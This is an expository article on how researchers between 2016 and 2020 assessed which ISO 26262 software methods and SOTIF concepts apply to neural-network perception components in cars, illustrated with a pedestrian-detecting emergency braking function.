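# Early Academic Mappings of Machine Learning onto ISO 26262 and SOTIF, 2016 to 2020

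## ISO 26262, SOTIF and software that is learned from data

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in November 2011 and the second in December 2018. The standard adapts IEC 61508, a more general safety standard, to the electrical and electronic systems in cars, including their software. It defines functional safety narrowly, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when such a system malfunctions. This covers both a brake controller that loses a sensor signal and a programming error that releases the brakes. Carmakers follow the standard voluntarily, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries. A new vehicle model must meet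 national and international rules, but no authority certifies the individual equipment inside it.

ISO's committee wrote the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 for software written by programmers. Within a few years carmakers were also using software learned from data, above all neural networks that recognise objects in camera images. Between 2016 and 2020 a small group of researchers examined which parts of the standard still made sense for such software. ISO was meanwhile preparing SOTIF, a second standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, and some of the researchers asked whether it would fill the gaps in ISO 26262. ISO sells the full texts of both standards. The free previews contain the scope and some of the definitions, and the public learns about many other clauses only from papers that quote them.

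### The pedestrian detector

A car that brakes by itself for pedestrians might use a camera behind the windscreen that sends images to a neural network. The network returns the position of each pedestrian it detects and a confidence score for each detection. Programmed software then calculates whether the paths of the car and the pedestrian will cross, and applies the brakes if the driver has not reacted. Delseny and colleagues list emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping among the functions that depend heavily on camera perception with machine learning.

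The pedestrian detector can miss a person, so that the car does not brake. It can also report a person where there is only a shadow or a poster, in which case the car brakes hard unnecessarily and the driver behind may run into it. Making the detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, so developers can't treat either error alone.

### From hazards to safety goals

Work under ISO 26262 begins with the vehicle, before anyone designs software. According to the contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), developers first define the system. They then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they analyse the situations where the system operates, identify hazards, classify the hazardous events and determine safety goals. A safety goal is a top-level requirement that, if met, keeps a hazard under control. For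 the braking function, one goal might be that the car must not brake fully when nothing is in its path.

The classification uses three criteria. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in the situation. No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists exposure classes from E0, "incredibly unlikely", to E4, high probability. Controllability is how well the people involved, usually the driver, could still avert the harm. The consultancy Kugler Maag points out that a pedestrian who jumps out of the way also counts.

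The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines it as one of four levels that specify the requirements and safety measures needed to avoid unreasonable risk, with D the most stringent and A the least. The class below A is QM, for quality management, where ordinary quality control is enough. The safety goal receives the ASIL of its hazard, and every safety requirement derived from the goal inherits it. A high rating for false full braking therefore also applies to the software that issues the brake command and, unless the design prevents it, to the detector whose output that software uses.

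The rating for a missed pedestrian depends a good deal on the level of automation. In an assisted car, the driver is still watching the road and can brake for a pedestrian the detector misses. In a driverless car nobody can, so the rating is higher even if the network is the same.

### The V model and the method tables

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software, and the early papers focused mostly on it. The whole standard follows the V model, in which developers describe what they are building in increasing detail down the left side of the V, then test the product against those descriptions up the right side, from the smallest piece to the whole. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2011), the left side consists of the software safety requirements, the architectural design, and the design and implementation of the software units, which are the smallest pieces that developers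 build and test separately. The right side consists of unit testing, integration testing and verification of the safety requirements.

Each level on the left of the V corresponds to one on the right. Unit tests show whether a unit does what its design prescribes, and integration tests show whether the units work together as the architecture prescribes. Delseny and colleagues identify requirements traceability as a main principle, under which an assessor should be able to trace a line of code back to a unit design, then to a safety requirement, and finally to the hazard that made the requirement necessary. The method relies on each level having a description complete enough to test against.

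For each phase Part 6 also lists methods in tables. A method is a specific technique, such as code inspection or a particular kind of test, and the table gives a degree of recommendation for each ASIL. Two plus signs mean that ISO highly recommends the method at that level, one plus sign means that ISO recommends it, and a small o means that ISO recommends neither for nor against it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce the table for handling errors in the software architecture:

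| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| 1b Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1c Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| 1d Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Graceful degradation means the system gives up part of its function in an orderly way when something fails. For example, the braking function may switch itself off and warn the driver. With independent parallel redundancy, two or more separate pieces of software do the same job at the same time, so an error in one does not necessarily affect the brakes. ISO 26262 makes no recommendation for or against this expensive method at ASIL A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D. Graceful degradation is the only method in the table that is highly recommended for an ASIL C system.

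Salay and colleagues counted 75 software methods in the tables of Part 6. Of these, 34 apply to single units and the rest to the architecture. A company that claims compliance must meet every requirement, but the general rules of Part 6 allow two exceptions. The company may have tailored its safety activities in advance so that the requirement does not apply, or it may give a rationale for not complying, which must pass an assessment. Developers of learned software could in principle use the second exception for every method that makes no sense for a neural network, but they would have to argue each case without guidance from the standard.

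### A second standard for hazards without a malfunction

Suppose the camera, the processor and all the software in the example work exactly as their developers built them, but the detector still misses a pedestrian standing against a low sun. ISO 26262 is little help here, because the 2011 edition covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. It excludes a system's "nominal performance", which is how well the system does its job when nothing is broken.

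According to Delseny and colleagues, it became clear during the revision of ISO 26262 from 2016 to 2018 that a complementary approach was needed, because the limitations of equipment could violate a safety goal without any failure in the vehicle. A separate working group took up the problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and Salay and colleagues cited its document in 2017 as under development. The revised ISO 26262 appeared in December 2018 with new material on trucks, buses, motorcycles and semiconductors. ISO's list of the main changes does not mention machine learning.

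In January 2019 the working group's text came out as ISO/PAS 21448. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, describe a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) as a document close to a planned standard that ISO issues early to meet market needs. ISO must turn a PAS into a full standard within six years or withdraw it. The specification, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2019), was meant mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human remains responsible for driving. The full standard, ISO 21448, replaced it in June 2022 and extended the scope to all levels of driving automation. Its introduction (ISO, 2022) lists an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor inputs among the possible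 causes of the hazards it covers, and adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard's collective term for such weaknesses is functional insufficiency.

SOTIF work sorts the situations a car may meet by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves safely in them, rather than following the V model. This gives four areas, shown here with examples for the pedestrian detector.

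| Area | Situations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | An adult crosses in daylight; the team has tested this and the car brakes |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | Low sun shines into the lens; the team has seen the detector miss people |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | A person carries a large board that hides the body; nobody has thought of it, and the detector fails |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | A situation that nobody has tested but that the car would handle |

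The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3, which Henriksson and colleagues describe as a process with two steps. Identifying a hazard moves a situation from area 3 to area 2, because the team now knows about it, and mitigating the hazard moves the situation to area 1. In the example, a test drive at dusk might reveal the trouble with the low sun, and the team might then add a second sensor or restrict the function to conditions it can handle.

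Area 3 is the difficult one because nobody can list its contents. Delseny and colleagues report the 2019 document's approach to it for emergency braking. Developers estimate from accident data how often rear-end collisions happen without the function. The function must cause the hazardous event less often than that, and from this condition they calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need at each speed limit. They repeat the process until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Some unsafe situations will remain unknown, and the procedure is meant to show that they are rare.

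### Components that learn from data

Salay and colleagues distinguish programmed from learned components by where their behaviour comes from. A programmed component is implemented by developers in a programming language, even if a tool generates the code, while a learned component is a model that acquired its behaviour through training. In the braking example, the detector is learned and the software that decides whether to brake is programmed.

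Most learned components in the early papers are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. The developers choose the number and arrangement of the layers but not the weights, of which a network for camera images may have millions.

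Training sets the weights θ of a network, which computes a function *h*<sub>θ</sub>. Delseny and colleagues concentrate on supervised learning, in which developers collect pairs (*x*, *u*), where *x* is an input such as a camera image and *u* is the correct answer, such as boxes that human labellers have drawn around the pedestrians. A loss function measures how far *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is from *u* across the examples. An algorithm changes θ in small steps to reduce this error, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

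Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the network and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how often the finished network errs on new images. Safety engineers use "validation" more broadly. In ISO 21448 it means assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet the criteria for acceptable risk, so a good result on the validation set does not mean that the car has been validated in this sense.

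Salay and colleagues name four characteristics of learned components that matter for safety. Many of the models are hard to interpret, so an assessor has difficulty gaining confidence in them. Even a good model has an error rate and will sometimes fail. The models' behaviour also depends on a training set that cannot contain every possible input and may hold too few of the rare, dangerous cases. Finally, retraining on the same examples can produce a network with quite different weights, even if it behaves much like the old one. A developer who retrains the pedestrian detector to fix one fault may therefore have to repeat much of the earlier safety assessment, whereas a programmer can usually correct one line of code without changing the rest.

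### The papers from 2016 to 2020

Most of the papers that went through ISO 26262 clause by clause worked from the 2011 edition, as Salay and colleagues did, because the second edition came out only in December 2018. The concern itself is older. Spanfelner and colleagues had examined in 2012 how well ISO 26262 suited driver assistance systems, and had questioned whether anyone could fully specify a function that perceives its surroundings. The main papers since then are these:

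- **2016:** Koopman and Wagner, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, on obstacles to certifying self-driving cars, machine learning among them.
- **2016:** Varshney, *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, a theoretical treatment that is not specific to cars.
- **2017:** Martin and colleagues, *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, on whether ISO 26262 can cope with the complexity of automated driving.
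- **2017:** Henzel, Winner and Lattke, a German paper on assuring driver assistance systems that use machine-learned algorithms.
- **2017:** Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, on hazard analysis and the software methods of Part 6.
- **2017:** Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, on the structure of an assurance argument, a documented case that a system is acceptably safe.
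- **2018:** Salay and Czarnecki, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, a longer assessment of the software requirements in ISO 26262, with proposals for adapting them.
- **2018:** Henriksson, Borg and Englund, *Automotive Safety and Machine Learning*, first results of a study on how to adapt ISO 26262.
- **2019:** Borg and colleagues, *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review of verification and validation for machine learning, with a study of the challenges in the car industry.
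- **2019:** Henriksson and colleagues, a conference paper on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs to a neural network, which they later extended.
- **2020:** Willers and colleagues, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, on perception tasks where errors can endanger people.
- **2020:** the first version, in June, of the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, which compares practice in cars, trains and aircraft.

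## Which ISO 26262 software methods apply to a learned component

A team that develops the pedestrian detector under ISO 26262 must decide how to handle each entry in the method tables of Part 6. Some entries are easy to apply, since testers can give a neural network camera images and check its answers regardless of how its weights were produced. Others tell programmers how to write clear code, but no programmer wrote the part of the detector that recognises people. Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada sorted the entries in September 2017. Two of these researchers went through every requirement of Part 6 in August 2018, and several later studies built on their results.

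### Five areas where learning makes a difference

Salay and colleagues began with all ten parts of the 2011 edition and treated a learned component as a special type of software component. They called an area of the standard "impacted" if it was relevant to software components and learned components should be treated differently there from other software. They found five such areas, in the hazard analysis of Part 3 and the software development of Part 6.

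Hazard identification in ISO 26262 is too narrow for learned components because the standard ties a hazard to a malfunction. A driver who overestimates a steering assistant may stop watching the road and, over time, lose the skill to step in. Somebody can then come to harm although nothing in the car has malfunctioned, so Salay and colleagues recommended a wider definition of hazard. They were less concerned about the unusual failures of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A car trained this way might break traffic laws to arrive sooner. It might also learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors, so that it no longer registers how close other cars are and avoids the penalty for tailgating. Engineers can trace both failures to a fault in the reward, so the existing rules cover them.

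Training can introduce faults that programmed software does not have, in the choice of examples, the learning algorithm or the arrangement of the network's layers. These faults still cause an ordinary kind of failure, a wrong output for some input. Developers can therefore keep the failure analysis that ISO 26262 prescribes, but they need new tools for it, such as one that traces misclassifications back to bad training examples.

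Training sets are a separate area because the left side of the V model presupposes a complete description of what a component must do, which a set of examples does not provide. Another area is the level at which a company uses learning. In 2016, researchers trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, with no separate units for finding the lane or planning the path. Retraining can change any internal structure such a network develops, so an assessor has no stable units to examine. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO not encourage this design. In the rest of their assessment, they assumed that programmers write the architecture and that learning takes place only inside single units.

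The remaining area is the list of methods itself.

### Sorting the 34 unit methods

Because of that assumption, Salay and colleagues charted results only for the 34 methods that apply to single units, not the 41 that apply to the architecture. They put each of the 34 into one of three categories.

| Verdict | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies unchanged | Analysis of boundary values | Testers need only the inputs and outputs |
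| Applies if adapted | Walk-through | Reviewers cannot follow the weights of a neural network as they follow code |
| Does not apply | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to a programmer's variable names |

Most of the methods that apply unchanged to a learned component are black-box methods, for which it doesn't matter how the unit was built. In boundary value analysis, for example, testers choose inputs at the edges of a range, such as speeds just below and just above the one at which a function switches off. A walk-through, in which a programmer leads colleagues through the code step by step, is not a black-box method. Fault injection is an exception, because engineers deliberately damage the software itself to see how it behaves. In a neural network, they can do this by cutting connections or changing weights at random.

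About 40 per cent of the 34 methods, or roughly 14, do not apply at all. The share is much the same among the recommended methods and among the highly recommended ones.

Methods that apply unchanged make up a larger share of the highly recommended group than of the whole list, but this helps developers less than it seems to, because Salay and colleagues found most of these methods at the lower ASILs. They did not give a reason, but one may be that ISO highly recommends more methods as the ASIL rises. In the table for error handling, the number grows from none at ASIL A to two at ASIL D. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) reports that ISO highly recommends 27 of the 34 unit methods at ASIL D. Only seven are left out, so the 27 must include at least half of the 14 or so that do not apply. They also include inspection, static code analysis and strict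 code coverage measures, all of which examine the code itself. At ASIL A the group is smaller, and a few black-box tests can make up much of it.

The methods that apply unchanged to a learned component help least at high ASILs, which is a problem for the detector in a driverless car because its ASIL is high.

### Requirements stated by intent

Salay and colleagues attribute the gap to the tables' assumption that software is written in an imperative language such as C or Java, in which a programmer writes a sequence of commands that change stored values. The methods also fit other established styles badly, such as functional and logic programming. The 40 per cent figure therefore partly reflects ISO's assumptions about code, not only what is peculiar to learning. The published assessment does not repeat the count for a functional program, which would have separated the two.

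Salay and colleagues proposed stating each requirement in terms of its intent and how mature a technique must be, without prescribing a particular technique. For example, ISO 26262 advises against using a variable name more than once because a reader who confuses two variables may overlook a bug. The intent is that people should be able to understand and trust the implementation. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques. A C programmer would still use distinct names, while the developer of a learned component would look for a technique that makes a trained model easier to understand.

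A requirement of this kind stays valid when one family of programming languages goes out of date, and a company would no longer need the exception for justified non-compliance for every rule about code. But compliance may be harder to judge. An assessor can check in minutes whether programmers reused variable names, while two assessors may well disagree about whether a heat map over a camera image makes a network clear. The word "accepted" is meant to settle such disputes, but it can do so only if the profession has reached some consensus. A year after the proposal, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, judged that most good practice in machine learning had yet to achieve consensus, and named the lack of accepted design principles as a gap in the assurance of learned components. In 2018, the developers of a detector would therefore have had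 hardly any recognised way to meet this sensible requirement.

### The clause-by-clause assessment of 2018

Salay and Czarnecki considered every requirement in Part 6. For each requirement that learning affected, they restated it, interpreted it for a learned component, judged how far it applied and proposed a change where possible. They wrote new requirements for matters that learning makes important but Part 6 did not cover. They covered only supervised learning and again assumed that learning takes place only inside individual components.

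They counted 83 methods, against 75 the year before, and did not comment on the difference. Their breakdown shows that the eight extra methods are coding guidelines, such as the use of a safe subset of a language. The six groups that concern units contain 4, 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 methods, again a total of 34.

Salay and Czarnecki sum up the reasoning of ISO 26262 as the principle that if developers work with adequate rigour, the remaining risk from software failures falls to an acceptable level. The methods matter so much because the standard relies on this principle and does not require software developers to measure an error rate and show that it is low enough. Best practices prevent faults, verification and testing find them, and fault tolerance stops the remaining ones from causing failures. If a large part of these methods cannot be applied to a learned component, the argument from rigour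 becomes weak however well the component scores on its test images. Salay and Czarnecki added that the SOTIF document then in preparation would not supply a substitute, because it dealt with performance limitations in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests but not in software development.

Their verdicts on the clauses that learning affects are as follows.

| Clause | Subject | Verdict for a learned component |
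|---|---|---|
| 5.4.6 | Choice of programming language | Mostly does not apply, though modular structure can help people interpret a model |
| 5.4.7 | Coding guidelines | Mostly does not apply, though low complexity and naming conventions can help in the same way |
| 6.4.1 | Software safety requirements | Applies in part; amended |
| 6.4.8 | Verification of those requirements | Applies; amended |
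| 7.4.14 | Error detection in the architecture | Applies, but three of the six methods depend on a partial specification |
| 7.4.15 | Error handling in the architecture | Applies |
| 8.4.2 | Notations for unit design | Applies, but standard notations may not exist yet |
| 8.4.3 | Specification of each unit | Applies in part, for the same reason as 6.4.1 |
| 8.4.4 | Design principles for units | Does not apply |
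| 8.4.5 | Verification of units | Applies in general, but depends heavily on interpretability |
| 9.4.3 | Methods of unit testing | Applies in general; some methods need adaptation |
| 9.4.4 | Derivation of test cases | Applies as far as a partial specification reaches |
| 9.4.5 | Structural coverage | Does not apply directly, but similar measures exist; amended |
| 9.4.6 | Likeness of test and target environment | Applies, and matters more than for programmed software |

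Only clause 8.4.4 fails completely, which is a much milder result than 40 per cent. The results differ because ISO divides its tables unevenly. Clause 8.4.4 alone lists ten design principles, including initialising variables, limiting the use of pointers and avoiding unconditional jumps. These ten may account for most of the 14 or so methods counted as inapplicable in 2017. If ISO had written one principle about clear code instead of ten, the 40 per cent figure would have been far lower, but a neural network would have been no easier to assess.

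Three clauses were reworded. Under 6.4.1, the safety requirements for a learned component would consist of the strongest partial specification that developers can write, meaning a formal constraint on every input-output pair, and a specification of the training, validation and test data. Under 6.4.8, the team would also have to show that the requirements together cover the range of possible inputs. Under 9.4.5, any test cases that developers add because coverage was too low would have to comply with the data specification.

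The twelve new requirements follow the order of development:

- One concerns the decision to use learning at all. Developers must assess whether a programmed component could meet the safety requirement, and if it could, they must program it.
- Three concern data. Developers must collect a data set, check it against its specification and quantify the uncertainty in it.
- Three concern the choice of model and features. Developers must choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, prefer a type with the partial specification built in, and show that every feature the model uses has a causal relation to its output.
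- Two concern training. Developers must analyse whether the training procedure is adequate, for instance whether the loss function represents safety, and must build the partial specification into training as far as possible.
- Three concern validation and testing. Developers must lay down how they split the data, validate the trained model and choose its settings, and analyse why each test passed or failed.

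The rule on whether to use learning would change the design of many systems. Salay and Czarnecki compare two requirements, to detect all pedestrians within ten metres and to detect all obstacles within ten metres. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can define an obstacle precisely, and programmed software can find obstacles with lidar (a laser scanner) and radar. Since every pedestrian is also an obstacle, the second requirement is stricter and may be enough for a function that only has to avoid collisions. It is not enough if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which is a person.

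Other items on the list are harder to satisfy. The average brightness of an image may correlate with the presence of pedestrians in a particular data set, and the causal rule would forbid a detector to rely on it. But a deep network forms its own features during training, so its developers would need a reliable explanation of the network to tell whether it uses brightness, or whether a test passed for the right reason. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that much of the content of their requirements is still a matter of research. They also do not grade the new requirements by ASIL, as ISO 26262 grades its methods, so a company could not tell from them how much more work a detector needs at ASIL D than at ASIL A.

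### The impact score

Salay and Czarnecki also tried to put a number on the damage. They saw two obstacles to assurance, the lack of a complete specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained model, and calculated how much of ISO's verification and testing each would leave intact. Verification here means examining a design or its implementation, for example by inspection or formal proof. Testing means running the software. For each ASIL *a* the score is

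*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

Both sums run over all methods *m* of the given type. *C*(*m*) is 1 if developers can still use the method under the given condition and 0 otherwise. *R*(*m*, *a*) is the method's weight at ASIL *a*, which is 2 if ISO highly recommends the method and 1 if ISO recommends it. A method without a recommendation presumably has a weight of 0. The published figure is the average over the four ASILs.

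| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but no interpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of both verification and testing is lost, because there is nothing to compare the software with. Without interpretability, three quarters of verification is lost, but testing is hardly affected because a tester does not need to understand how the software reached its answer. The scores vary little between ASILs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03.

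The error-handling table from the previous section shows how the weights work. It is the only table whose degrees of recommendation Salay and Czarnecki reproduce. Suppose a carmaker cannot build a second, independent pedestrian detector, so it cannot use independent parallel redundancy but can use the other three methods. At ASIL D the weights of the four methods are 1, 2, 2 and 1, which total 6. The three usable methods total 4, so *S*(D) = 4/6, or about 0.67. At ASIL C the weights are 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the score is 4/5, or 0.80. At ASIL A and B independent parallel redundancy has no weight, so the score is 1. The average of the four scores is about 0.87.

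This example does not reproduce any of the published values, because those cover verification and testing, while error handling belongs to fault tolerance. Checking those values requires the full tables from the standard and the value of *C* for each method, but Salay and Czarnecki did not print their *C* values.

The pedestrian detector also fits neither row of the table, because it both lacks a complete specification and has a network that is hard to interpret. A method that applies with both problems present must also apply with either one alone, so the applicable share is at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

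In 2017 Salay and colleagues counted black-box methods as applying unchanged because these methods don't depend on how developers built the component. They do depend on whether anyone has specified what the component should do, so some of them work only in part for a perception function. A tester who wants to analyse boundary values, for example, has to know where the boundaries lie, and no document lists them for the appearance of a pedestrian. In their 2018 scores, Salay and Czarnecki accepted requirements-based tests only up to the scope of the partial specification.

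Neither study measured how well a method finds faults. The score gives two highly recommended methods equal weight, even if one would reveal most of a network's dangerous errors and the other hardly any.

### Two experts and seven methods

Both assessments rest on the judgement of one research group, and neither publication reports that a second person classified the methods separately. Henriksson and colleagues, of the engineering firm Semcon and the research institute RISE in Sweden, consulted practitioners. They discussed the 75 methods at a workshop and narrowed the study to those that ISO requires for ASIL D. They then sent the list to two experts on functional safety in the car industry, who answered in writing within two weeks. The researchers later interviewed the experts separately, for 48 and 30 minutes, and the experts checked the transcripts.

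Of the 27 unit methods that ISO highly recommends at ASIL D, seven needed adaptation according to the classification of Salay and colleagues. The experts proposed how to adapt them:

| Method | Proposed adaptation |
|---|---|
| Semi-formal notations | Apply them to the training phase |
| Inspection | Inspect the training tools and the design of the network |
| Semi-formal verification | Apply it to the training phase |
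| Static code analysis | Current tools suffice |
| Back-to-back comparison test | Add requirements on test cases and on sensitivity |
| Branch coverage | Current tools suffice |
| MC/DC, a stricter form of coverage | Current tools suffice |

Henriksson and colleagues made three suggestions based on what the two experts had in common. Requirements should apply to the network's training and architecture design instead of the finished network, because people can examine those but learn little from individual connections. Developers should examine how sensitive the network is to small disturbances of its input. They should also design test cases more carefully and use methods that detect when a network is uncertain or receives input outside its training data.

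The study is a weak check on the count. The experts received the list with the comments of Salay and colleagues already attached, so they were responding to existing verdicts instead of forming their own. There were only two experts, and Henriksson and colleagues call their findings initial results. The paper is also inconsistent on coverage, which is listed in the table as covered by current tools, while in the text Henriksson and colleagues call full branch coverage of a neural network irrelevant.

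The list of seven also allows a comparison of two assessments by the same Canadian group. In 2017 the group classed as adaptable the back-to-back comparison test, in which developers run a design model and the finished code on the same inputs and compare the results. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki wrote that this test does not apply to learned components. The group judged in 2017 that semi-formal notations needed adaptation, but in 2018 Salay and Czarnecki found them already in use, for example in the common diagrams of a network's layers. With only 34 methods, each such change shifts the total by about three percentage points, so the figure of 40 per cent is best read as a rough proportion.

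### Workshops, literature and a survey in Sweden

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a larger study from the same Swedish project, examined what practitioners found difficult, without going through the tables. It combined four kinds of evidence: six workshops with partners that included Volvo's truck business and Volvo Cars, related work collected informally during the discussions, a systematic literature review, and an online questionnaire that 49 practitioners answered in July and August 2017. The review used snowballing, which means following the references and citations of a starting set of papers, and grew from 14 papers to 64 in five rounds.

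At the workshops the participants ran into questions that a company would have to settle before it could even start on the method tables:

- Does a deep neural network count as a single software unit or as a larger component?
- Can a company treat a misclassification like a hardware failure, and if so, do the target values that ISO sets for hardware failures apply?
- What does complete test coverage mean for a neural network, and how much is enough?
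- Which measures of accuracy belong in the requirements, and can they serve as targets for verification?

Salay and colleagues assumed an answer to the question about units, so their count covers only 34 of the 75 methods. The question about hardware is more fundamental. ISO 26262 allows for random hardware failures and limits how often they may occur. It sets no such limits for software, where known errors are meant to be repaired. If misclassifications counted as hardware failures, a company could base its safety argument on a measured error rate, and the tables of software methods would matter much less.

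Twenty of the survey's 49 respondents worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations found it particularly hard to verify and validate functions that rely on machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. Eighteen called simulated test cases an extremely promising solution, but respondents were less enthusiastic about process guidelines. None considered themselves experts in machine learning. Borg and colleagues recruited the respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, so the proportions may not hold for the industry as a whole.

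Of the 64 papers in the literature review, 29 dated from 2002 to 2007 and dealt mostly with neural networks for flight control. Another 25, from 2013 to 2016, dealt mostly with cars. Borg and colleagues concluded that carmakers could learn from aerospace, whose safety standards make similar demands for verification. None of the solutions they found addressed how to specify requirements, which is one of the two obstacles behind the impact score.

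They reached the same qualitative conclusion about the methods as the Canadian group. They wrote that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing do not work for deep networks, and that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs". But they cited Salay and colleagues for the point about reviews and coverage, and did not repeat the count. Markus Borg and Cristofer Englund also took part in both Swedish studies. The agreement with the Canadian count shows that practitioners recognised the problem, but it does not independently confirm the 40 per cent figure.

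Salay and colleagues had recommended changes to ISO 26262, but Borg and colleagues did not believe in quick fixes and thought that the gap would probably need new standards. They argued that safety engineering is conservative by design and that a standard records the best established practice, so it will always lag behind a field that moves as fast as deep learning.

### Mapping the whole life cycle

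Other researchers studied where training a network belongs in an existing development process instead of examining individual methods. Fabio Falcini and Giuseppe Lami, of the Italian research institute ISTI-CNR, started from Automotive SPICE, a model carmakers use to assess how well their suppliers run software development. *Deep Learning in Automotive Software* (Falcini and Lami, 2017) gives training data a pivotal place in development. Falcini and Lami devised a deep learning life cycle called the W-model, and in *Deep learning in automotive* (Falcini and Lami, 2017) they mapped its phases to those of Automotive SPICE to expose the open issues. In a short account of this work, they describe placing the software part of the Automotive SPICE V model on top of the W-model, and remark that the same approach may suit ISO 26262. A company can use their mapping to see which process should be responsible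 for the training data. The mapping does not affect the count, because a process assessment does not cover whether a method such as MC/DC suits a neural network.

Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, took the opposite approach to the Canadian group. They surveyed recent machine learning literature for techniques that could help meet the requirements of ISO 26262, and mapped them to the phases of the V model. Such a survey can supply candidate techniques for meeting an intent-based requirement, whereas the tables in Part 6 offer only methods for code.

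The most detailed mapping came from engineers at exida, a functional safety company. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, went through the work products of the standard, which are the documents that a project has to produce as evidence. For each one that learning affects they described what a team should add, with a lane-keeping system as the example. A selection shows the range:

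| Part | Work product | Content in the lane-keeping example |
|---|---|---|
| 3, concept | Item definition | The function works on dry motorways in daylight, up to 120 km/h |
| 3, concept | Hazard analysis | The system misreads the lane because of an unfamiliar pattern; the safety goal is to prevent lane departure |
| 4, system | Technical safety concept | Two different algorithms with separate cameras, and a vote between their results |
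| 4, system | Safety analysis | Both networks have a similar design and the same training data, so they are not diverse enough |
| 6, software | Safety requirements | Two people label each image, and a third labels a random tenth of them again |
| 6, software | Verification report | The runtime monitor does not recognise winter conditions, so the function can be switched on in them |
| 7, operation | Field observation | The car detects unfamiliar inputs and reduces the function |
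| 8, supporting processes | Change management | A new law makes new test cases mandatory, and the team retrains the network |

The exida engineers rejected the restriction to Part 6 and to single units that both Canadian assessments rely on. For example, two diverse networks may each need their own graphics processor, but if the machine-learning engineers join only at the software stage, the hardware design may already be fixed with room for only one. A mapping that extends up to the vehicle can also expose errors that software tests miss. A network may meet its targets on the test images, and road tests may then show that the data requirements were incomplete.

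Radlak and colleagues report from the Canadian count that developers can use 70 per cent of the highly recommended unit methods directly or with adaptation, whereas the 2017 text implies about 60 per cent. They do not show how they derived their figure. Besides the 2018 report, they cite the version of the 2017 paper that Salay and colleagues published with the engineering society SAE in April 2018, which may give different figures from the earlier text. They object that the count does not show how effective the methods are against the new kinds of fault that learning brings.

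They did not repeat the classification, and they expressly left open which test techniques suit machine learning. They did, however, call back-to-back testing an important part of verification, because a team may train a network in one software framework and run a converted version in the car, and has to check that the two give the same answers. Salay and Czarnecki had ruled out this method a year earlier. The two positions are compatible because they concern different comparisons. A neural network has no separate design model to compare with its code, but it often exists in a training version and a vehicle version, which can be compared with each other.

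Radlak and colleagues took the opposite view to the Swedish group on the future of the standard, fearing that a dedicated standard would take years to negotiate and might contradict existing ones. They argued that ISO 26262 already leaves room for interpretation, since it names techniques such as the fault injection test without defining them in detail, and that the industry could work out equivalents for learned software. This is close to the proposal to state requirements by intent, but needs no change to the standard's text. They presented their scheme as a preliminary proposal until a dedicated standard existed. They had not validated it on a complete project, which they thought would take more resources than any single manufacturer has. Iyenghar (2025), in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, still proposed extending ISO 26262 with life cycle phases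 for machine learning.

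## The specification gap

In the pedestrian example, testers can check the braking software against a specification that states whether the brakes must come on for any position and speed of the pedestrian and the car. The detector's input is a grid of pixel values, and no specification states which grids show a pedestrian. The specification gap is this lack of a complete statement of what a component must do for every input. In the impact score, this gap alone removes about half of ISO's verification and testing methods.

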